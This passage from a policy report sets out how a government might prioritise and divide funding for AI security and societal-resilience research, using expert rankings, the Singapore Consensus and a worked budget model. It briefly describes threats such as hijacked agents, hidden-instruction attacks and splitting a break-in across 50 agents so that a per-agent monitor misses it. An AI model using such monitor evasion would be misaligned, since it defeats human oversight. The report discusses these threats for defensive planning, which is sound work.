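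Irving's career also supports the opposite view, since he worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before joining the government. AISI has recruited many other experts. Some people will accept less pay for work they can't do elsewhere, such as comparing several companies' unreleased models or using secret intelligence. Governments can make recruitment easier with higher pay scales for a few jobs, faster security checks and short contracts. DARPA has long relied on programme managers who serve fixed terms.

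People who leave government can still be useful to it. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, moved to the University of Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government and became a co-leader of a project on how governments and AI companies can protect advanced models from theft and manipulation. Open Philanthropy funded the project, and its recommendations are meant for the kind of officials Martin used to work with.

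A government programme would also need fewer experts than the competition for them suggests. The bulletin estimates that Coefficient Giving has about 70 staff on AI safety, so each handles roughly $14 million of grants a year. A government would need more staff because it has more rules to follow, but it could still run a large programme with only a few dozen people who understand the field well, because it could pay universities and companies to do the research.

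Much of the work on malicious AI can be done by people who can't train a frontier model. Hospitals need network engineers to install updates, and trials of fraud warnings need psychologists and statisticians. Governments already employ or fund many such people, and AI companies have less reason to outbid governments for them. The staff shortage is most serious in a few jobs, such as testing the newest models and looking for backdoors in them. A government that can offer competitive salaries for only a few posts should offer them for these jobs.

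## Expert rankings and a worked research budget

Once a government knows what companies and foundations already fund, it still has to choose among many possible projects. Two groups of experts published priorities in 2026. In July, Gekker and colleagues scored and ranked projects for making AI more secure, while the 2026 Singapore Consensus sets out an agreed research agenda without scores. Neither group divided up a budget, so an official using their work would have to do that separately.

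### How 14 people ranked 68 projects

Gekker and colleagues invited 30 senior specialists to preliminary interviews, and five accepted. After those interviews the researchers listed 60 possible projects. Fourteen experts (seven from industry, four from government and three from civil society) then met at a workshop and suggested more. The researchers removed duplicates, and the experts then rated each project's importance from 1 to 5.

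Before averaging the ratings, the researchers converted them to a much steeper scale, which they thought better matched the wording of their scoring guide. A 1 became −10, a 2 became 0, a 3 became 1, a 4 became 10 and a 5 became 100.

This scale gives a few enthusiasts a lot of influence. If ten people all rate a project 4, it scores 10, but if three of them rate it 5 instead, it scores 37. The top project scored 46.89 and the tenth 35.20. With 14 people voting, changing two votes from 4 to 5 adds nearly 13 points, which would have lifted the tenth project to the top. The order within the top ten therefore means little. Gekker and colleagues accept that their scale may amplify extreme ratings.

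Seven more experts estimated the effort each project would need, counting coordination and organisational difficulty as well as money. Two researchers searched public sources for substantial projects that already had the same aim. They then calculated

cost-effectiveness = importance ÷ (effort × (existing projects + 1)).

A project with an importance of 30 and an effort of 5 would score 6 if nobody else was working on it, and 2 if two other groups were. The formula divides the credit equally among groups, so a small team counts as much as a billion-dollar programme, and it mostly leaves out secret work.

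In practice the formula mainly favours projects that are easy and that few others have started, because the divisor varies far more than the importance score. Among the projects on either list, the highest importance score is about five times the lowest, while the divisor varies more than 400-fold. The formula therefore suits a small foundation better than a government, which can afford difficult projects.

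| Rank | Most important | Most cost-effective |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | National strategy to deter theft or sabotage of AI | Public collection of security guidance |
| 2 | Sharing information about threats and incidents | Specifications for expert red-teaming |
| 3 | Permissions for AI agents | Plans for responding to incidents |
| 4 | Confidential computing | Risk management for AI agents |
| 5 | AI that writes more secure code | Study of how AI could attack the computers it runs on |
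| 6 | Joint public and private investment | Sharing information about threats and incidents |
| 7 | Audits of AI companies and systems | Technical security standards |
| 8 | Tamper-proof hardware for model weights | Analysis of how new AI abilities affect society |
| 9 | Proofs that an AI system cannot take certain actions | Common vocabulary |
| 10 | Risk management for AI agents | Background checks for staff |

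Confidential computing uses hardware to protect a model and its data while they are in use, so that even someone who controls the computer can't easily copy them.

Information sharing and risk management for agents are on both published lists, partly because the researchers merged three similar projects into one on information sharing. This freed a place on the importance list for risk management, which had come eleventh. In the original scores, the only project in both top tens was a method for auditing AI companies and systems, which came eighth for importance and second for cost-effectiveness. The published cost-effectiveness list omits it. A government could pay to develop a common auditing method and let the companies pay for their own audits.

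### Who would profit from the priorities

Audits would also bring business to some of the researchers. Gekker, Lahav and Nevo work for Irregular, which sells audits, red-teaming and tests of AI models. Lahav and Nevo founded the company and own shares in it. A fourth author, Smith, co-founded Watertight AI, which makes tools for monitoring AI agents. The paper discloses these interests and acknowledges that several recommendations could expand the market for both companies' services. Irregular's staff also helped design the interviews and the workshop.

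RAND, which employs several of the other authors, sent the paper to independent reviewers with no financial stake in the recommendations. The reviewers read the full disclosure first. RAND asked them to look for ways the method could favour the authors with commercial interests, and to check that the evidence supported the recommendations.

That is a sensible precaution, but a reviewer can't tell what a workshop with different guests would have chosen. The cost-effectiveness list omits audits, which is a small sign that nobody was simply promoting Irregular's services.

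### An earlier survey with a different formula

O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, asked a larger group about 105 technical topics. They invited 515 researchers, and 53 replied. Each person rated only the topics they knew, on importance and on whether an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant progress. Multiplying the two averages gave each topic a score of up to 25. Tests of whether models could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons came second, with about 20, but only three people had rated them.

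Survey respondents rated eight topics, including confidential computing and secure supply chains for AI, as highly important but too difficult for $10 million. Gekker and colleagues similarly ranked confidential computing fourth for importance, but it had the lowest cost-effectiveness score of any project on either list. Both results suggest a large programme lasting several years, which a government can fund more easily than most foundations can.

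Neither group was likely to choose work on predatory AI. O'Brien and colleagues defined importance as reducing the risk of harm that kills more than 100 people or costs more than $10 billion. Americans reported losing less than $1 billion to AI-related fraud in 2025. O'Brien and colleagues also left out measures far removed from the models. Gekker and colleagues recruited mainly specialists in AI, cyber security and national security, who would be unlikely to propose a trial of fraud warnings.

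### The Singapore Consensus

More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, including staff of American and Chinese AI companies, government institutes, universities and non-profit groups. The organisers drafted the document from existing reports, circulated it, discussed it at a meeting in May and then revised it.

Because the contributors had such different interests, their agreement that a topic matters is good evidence that it does. But nobody had to cut one topic to fund another, and they say they don't all agree on how to prioritise the research. An official can use the document to check for gaps, but not to decide how much to spend on each topic.

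For cyber-attacks, the contributors want harder tests of what models can do, tools that help defenders more than attackers, and faster patching, especially of critical infrastructure. They also want ways to monitor groups of AI agents. An attacker could divide a break-in among 50 agents, each doing something that looks harmless, so a monitor that watches one agent at a time would miss it.

For biological attacks, they recommend measuring how much a model improves an attacker's chances and deciding in advance how much risk is unacceptable. Developers would share filters that keep weapons-related text out of training data. They would lose little by sharing them, because none of them benefits from training on that text. Suppliers of synthetic DNA would screen orders worldwide, because a customer refused by one supplier could otherwise order from another country.

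The contributors want developers to test open-weight models before release by deliberately retraining them to do harm, as an attacker would. They also favour filtering the training data. In one experiment they cite, removing text about biological hazards made a model more than ten times as resistant to learning the subject later as safeguards added after training did. Methods that try to remove such knowledge from a finished model currently withstand only a short run of retraining, a few hundred steps. The contributors also want tools to trace where a harmful model came from.

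The first edition, in 2025, divided research into assessing risks, building safer systems and controlling systems in use. The 2026 edition added societal resilience as a fourth area, because incidents of misuse and malfunction had kept increasing despite efforts to prevent them. Open-weight models strengthen the case for resilience because their misuse is so hard to prevent.

Even so, much of the new pillar concerns AI systems, including work on giving agents identities and watermarking model outputs. The contributors considered only technical research on AI, so replacing a hospital's old equipment was outside their scope.

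### Where the priorities are thin

The table below sorts the main topics from both documents by threat and by stage. Topics in italics come from Gekker and colleagues, and the rest come from the consensus. A dash means neither document prioritises specific work of that kind.

| Threat | Prevent | Detect | Respond | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber-attacks | Harder tests of models; *AI that writes secure code* | Monitoring groups of agents; *sharing threat information* | Shutting down coordinated attacks | Faster patching |
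| Biological attacks | Training filters; removal of dangerous knowledge; DNA screening | – | – | – |
| Stolen or altered models | Training filters; *confidential computing; tamper-proof hardware; background checks* | Tracing a model's origin; *audits; red-teaming* | *Incident plans* | – |
| Hijacked AI agents | Defences against hidden instructions; *permissions* | Agent identities; live monitoring | Interrupting an agent; *reducing its access* | *Reversing its actions* |
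| Fraud and voice cloning | Teaching people to recognise scams | Detectors and watermarks | – | – |
| Sexual deepfakes | Training filters; removal of the ability to undress people | Detectors and watermarks | – | – |

Eight of the 24 cells are empty, four of them in the repair column. The consensus also calls for governments to prepare for biological attacks and for institutions to recover from disruption, but these calls are too general to help a funder choose a project.

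An empty cell doesn't always mean that more funding is needed. BARDA already spends about $1 billion a year on developing vaccines and treatments, so the gaps for biological attacks partly reflect which experts took part. The lack of a way to repair altered models may reflect how hard the problem is, given TrojAI's poor results with language models. The law already requires some remedies for fraud and sexual deepfakes, so testing how well they work may be the cheapest way to fill that gap.

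Responding to a biological attack takes steady funding as well as inventions. *Resilient Biosecurity in the Era of AI-Enabled Bioweapons* (2025) argues that companies are unlikely to maintain laboratories and production lines that stand idle until an emergency. It recommends stable public support for these facilities, which would do ordinary research in the meantime. It also calls for regular exercises to rehearse every step from spotting a dangerous genetic sequence to treating patients. Such an exercise might have revealed that VaxGen and the FDA disagreed about what evidence an emergency vaccine needed.

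### Dividing £100 million

Suppose a government has £100 million to spend on repairing software, detecting new pathogens and protecting people from cloned voices. That is modest compared with private investment in generative AI, which was $33.9 billion in 2024 according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, about 250 times as much.

Spending usually brings diminishing returns, because the best projects get money first. A simple way to represent this is

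benefit = V·x ÷ (x + 25),

where *x* is the total spending on that work in millions of pounds, from all sources, and *V* is the benefit that unlimited spending would bring. In this formula £25 million always buys half of *V*. If *V* is 400, the first £25 million brings 200 units of benefit and the next £25 million only about 67.

Let *V* be 900 for software repair, 400 for pathogen detection and 100 for voice cloning. These values are invented, and an official with different priorities could reverse their order.

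The best division is the one where moving a pound from one kind of work to another would gain nothing. That happens when an extra £1 million would bring the same benefit everywhere. From the formula, this marginal benefit is

25·V ÷ (x + 25)².

Before anyone has spent anything, it is 36 units for software repair, 16 for pathogen detection and 4 for voice cloning. The government can then spend the money in stages:

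1. The first £12.5 million all goes to software repair, which reduces its marginal benefit from 36 to 16.
2. Software repair and pathogen detection share the next £62.5 million, until an extra £1 million brings only 4 units in either. Software repair now has £50 million and pathogen detection £25 million.
3. All three share the last £25 million. Software repair gets £12.5 million of it, pathogen detection £8.3 million and voice cloning £4.2 million.

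The totals are £62.5 million, £33.3 million and £4.2 million. With a budget below £75 million, voice cloning would get nothing at all.

A shortcut is to make *x* + 25 proportional to the square root of *V*, which makes the marginal benefits equal. The square roots are 30, 20 and 10, which add up to 60. The three values of *x* + 25 must add up to 175, the £100 million plus three lots of 25. Software repair's share is 175 × 30/60 = 87.5, and subtracting 25 leaves £62.5 million.

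This division yields about 886 units of benefit, compared with 800 for three equal shares. Dividing the money in proportion to *V* would yield 884, so officials don't need to worry much about the exact figures.

### When companies already pay

If companies already spend £40 million on software repair, total spending is £140 million, so the three values of *x* + 25 must add up to 215. Software repair's part is 215 × 30/60 = 107.5, which means £82.5 million of spending on software repair. Companies already pay £40 million of that, leaving £42.5 million for the government.

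| | *V* | Public money if companies spend nothing | Company money | Public money if companies spend £40 million | Total with company money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software repair | 900 | £62.5m | £40m | £42.5m | £82.5m |
| Pathogen detection | 400 | £33.3m | – | £46.7m | £46.7m |
| Voice cloning | 100 | £4.2m | – | £10.8m | £10.8m |

Software repair is still the most important work and gets the most money in total, but companies have already paid for its most productive projects. The government's first £1 million would add about 5 units in software repair, compared with nearly 16 in pathogen detection. Pathogen detection therefore receives the most public money, although its *V* is less than half that of software repair.

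A ranking by importance alone can't show this. Gekker and colleagues allow for other people's work by counting projects, but an official needs to know how much money is going into the same work. The official should also treat promises and credits with caution.

Companies may also cut their own spending on software repair when the government funds it. If they cut 50p for every public pound spent there, each public pound buys only half as much extra work, and the best public shares become about £34 million, £52 million and £14 million. This is the additionality problem again, but the formula shows that partial replacement is a reason to reduce the public share for software repair, not to cut it to zero.

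### Changing the values

The largest uncertainty is *V*. Experts could estimate it, but the workshop's scores show that two votes can change a result a lot. Costs are no easier to estimate. Lohn (2025) notes in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* that published estimates of the cost of an offensive cyber operation differ by a factor of a million.

An official can't remove this uncertainty, so it makes sense to change the values and see which decisions stay the same. If voice cloning were four times as important as the official thought, with a *V* of 400, its share would rise from £4.2 million to £25 million. Keeping the original division would lose about 7 per cent of the possible benefit. That loss is tolerable overall, but it would fall mostly on victims of voice cloning.

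A rare catastrophe may deserve extra weight. A 1 per cent yearly chance of a £100 billion pandemic has the same average cost as £1 billion in losses from cyber-attacks every year. But a country can absorb a steady loss, while a pandemic might overwhelm the hospitals and public services the country needs for recovery. Bernardi and colleagues also warn that some kinds of harm could become permanent if nobody stops them early.

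Nobody can check a 1 per cent estimate for an event that has never happened, so anyone can justify almost any budget by imagining a large enough disaster. If officials quadrupled the *V* for pathogen detection, its share would rise to £60.7 million and voice cloning would get nothing. Britain's October package similarly gave most of its money to biosecurity and had no specific item for fraud. A government that wants to help current victims too could set aside a minimum for them before it applies the formula.

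| Assumption | Software repair | Pathogen detection | Voice cloning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original values | £62.5m | £33.3m | £4.2m |
| Companies spend £40 million on software repair | £42.5m | £46.7m | £10.8m |
| Companies withdraw 50p per public pound | £34.0m | £52.3m | £13.7m |
| Voice cloning is four times as important | £50.0m | £25.0m | £25.0m |
| Pathogen detection is four times as important | £39.3m | £60.7m | £0 |

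Software repair gets at least £34 million in all five cases, and pathogen detection at least £25 million. An official could commit those amounts now and hold the other £41 million until there is better evidence, although the five cases don't cover every possibility.

### Defences that need one another

The formula treats each kind of work separately, but defences affect one another. If a detector spots half of all attacks and staff can contain half of those, together they stop a quarter. A detector that spotted every attack would raise that to half, but without staff to respond it would stop none. Funding detection while leaving response to someone else could therefore achieve very little.

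Defences can also duplicate one another. *Defense in Depth* (2019) describes how a defender can get the same protection from many weak barriers or a few strong ones. Suppose an attacker has to pass three barriers that fail independently and each stop 90 per cent of attempts. Only one attempt in 1,000 gets through, so an attacker who tries ten times has about a 1 per cent chance of success. One who uses AI to try 1,000 times has a 63 per cent chance. Two more such barriers would bring that back down to about 1 per cent.

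But the barriers often don't fail independently. If all five run on the same software, one flaw in it may open them all. This is another reason to pay for methods that work differently, as NIST did with its backups for post-quantum cryptography.

The formula assumes that the first pound is the most productive, but small sums may achieve less than this implies. For example, £4.2 million might be too little to test a voice detector on several phone networks. If any sum below £10 million were useless, the official would have to choose between spending £10 million and spending nothing. On the original values, the total benefit would be about 882 units with the £10 million and 883 without it, so the formula would barely help the official choose.

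A partial defence can make things worse against an intelligent attacker. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) models a defender and an attacker who each choose how much to spend. An open system takes little effort to attack, and a very secure one isn't worth attacking. A moderately secure system can lead the attacker to spend more, because the extra effort makes success much more likely. In one of the paper's examples, where the attacker could gain $100,000 and each attempt costs $10,000, the defender should either spend enough to deter the attack or spend nothing. Real defenders can't measure an attacker's costs this precisely, but the result is a reason not to give every hospital a small, equal grant.

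### Whether more research helps defenders

The formula also assumes that more spending always reduces harm. Researchers who study the offence-defence balance ask whether this is true when attackers can also spend more or use the same inventions. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) defines the balance as how much each side has to invest to win. The idea comes from military studies, where an old rule of thumb is that an invader needs three times as many soldiers as the defender.

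Garfinkel and Dafoe asked in 2019 what happens as both sides increase their investment. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and the attacker and the defender each have the same chance of finding any one of them. Only flaws that the attacker finds and the defender misses are useful for an attack:

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Flaws left for the attacker |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9 |
| 50% | 25 |
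| 90% | 9 |
| 99% | 1 |

Better searching helps the attacker at first and the defender later, so stopping halfway could be the worst policy. But the table assumes that the defender fixes every flaw it finds. If both sides find 99 per cent of the flaws and the defender fixes only half of them in time, about 50 remain open to attack. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* makes a similar point about organisations that are slow to adopt new technology, which the theory favours only if they invest in defence.

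Lohn, of Georgetown University, collected nine arguments that attackers have the advantage and nine that defenders do. For example, attackers choose whom to strike and when, while defenders design their own networks, can watch everything that happens on them and can prepare backups. He concluded that AI would strengthen some of these advantages and weaken others, so there is no single answer to which side it favours. He thinks governments should instead ask how to move the balance towards defence.

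An attack usually takes several steps, each of which might expose the attacker. An October update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) sets this against the best-known argument that attackers have the advantage, which is that they need only one flaw while defenders must fix them all. If an attack takes five steps and the defender has a 20 per cent chance of noticing each, the defender will notice about two attacks in three. This favours spending on monitoring as well as on repair.

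Experimental evidence on whether AI favours attackers is mixed. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) reports contests in which AI agents attacked rivals' computers while defending their own. When a defence counted only if it kept services running, the success rates of attack and defence did not differ significantly. This weakens the claim that attackers must win, but the contests didn't reproduce how slowly real hospitals patch their systems.

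*The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) describes how an attacker can hide a new flaw in a patch that appears to fix an old one and send it to an overworked maintainer. Research cited in the paper found that such an attack costs about a thousandth as much as defending against it, and that automatic defences caught only about 62 per cent of the bad patches. Human reviewers have to catch the rest, so a repair budget should include money for them.

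A head start in AI may protect defenders less in biology than in software. According to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), even a very capable protein model might not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that someone had designed with a weaker model. This strengthens the case for defences that an attacker can't turn into a weapon, such as air filters, protective equipment and sewage monitoring.

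### What the work on adaptation adds

The offence-defence literature is mostly about who wins an attack, but Bernardi and colleagues also look at what happens before and after one. Some of their remedies would not appear in any ranking of AI research. For example, if fake videos had seriously distorted an election, a government could investigate openly and, in an extreme case, hold the vote again. Germany, India, Malawi and Serbia have all rerun elections, though not because of AI.

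They compare adaptation to AI with adaptation to climate change, which limits the damage from warming that emission cuts don't prevent. They cite an OECD estimate that 27 per cent of climate finance goes to adaptation. Nobody has shown that the same share would be right for AI, but a government could at least calculate its own figure. In every part of the budget, it matters how resources are divided between stopping attacks and recovering from them. *Agentic AI for Cyber Resilience* (2025) notes that money, computing power and staff time spent on prevention are not available for recovery.

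Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a cycle in which a society identifies a risk, chooses a response, measures whether it worked, and then expands, changes or drops it. They define resilience as the capacity to keep doing this. A research budget based on that idea would pay for measurement from the start and leave some money uncommitted.

Measuring resilience before an attack is harder than measuring the damage afterwards. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) proposes starting with the outcome a society wants and then identifying the capacities that should lead to it. For a hospital, the outcome might be treating emergency patients throughout a cyber-attack. The capacities might include offline records, staff who can work on paper and a spare supplier for blood tests. An inspector can check each capacity in an afternoon, but the hospital needs to run a drill to find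 out whether they work together.

According to the framework, coping and adapting can also conflict. A hospital that gets its old booking system running again within a day has coped well, but it may have restored the flaw that the attack exploited. Replacing the system would take longer and so score worse on recovery time. A funder should therefore also check whether the same attack would succeed again.
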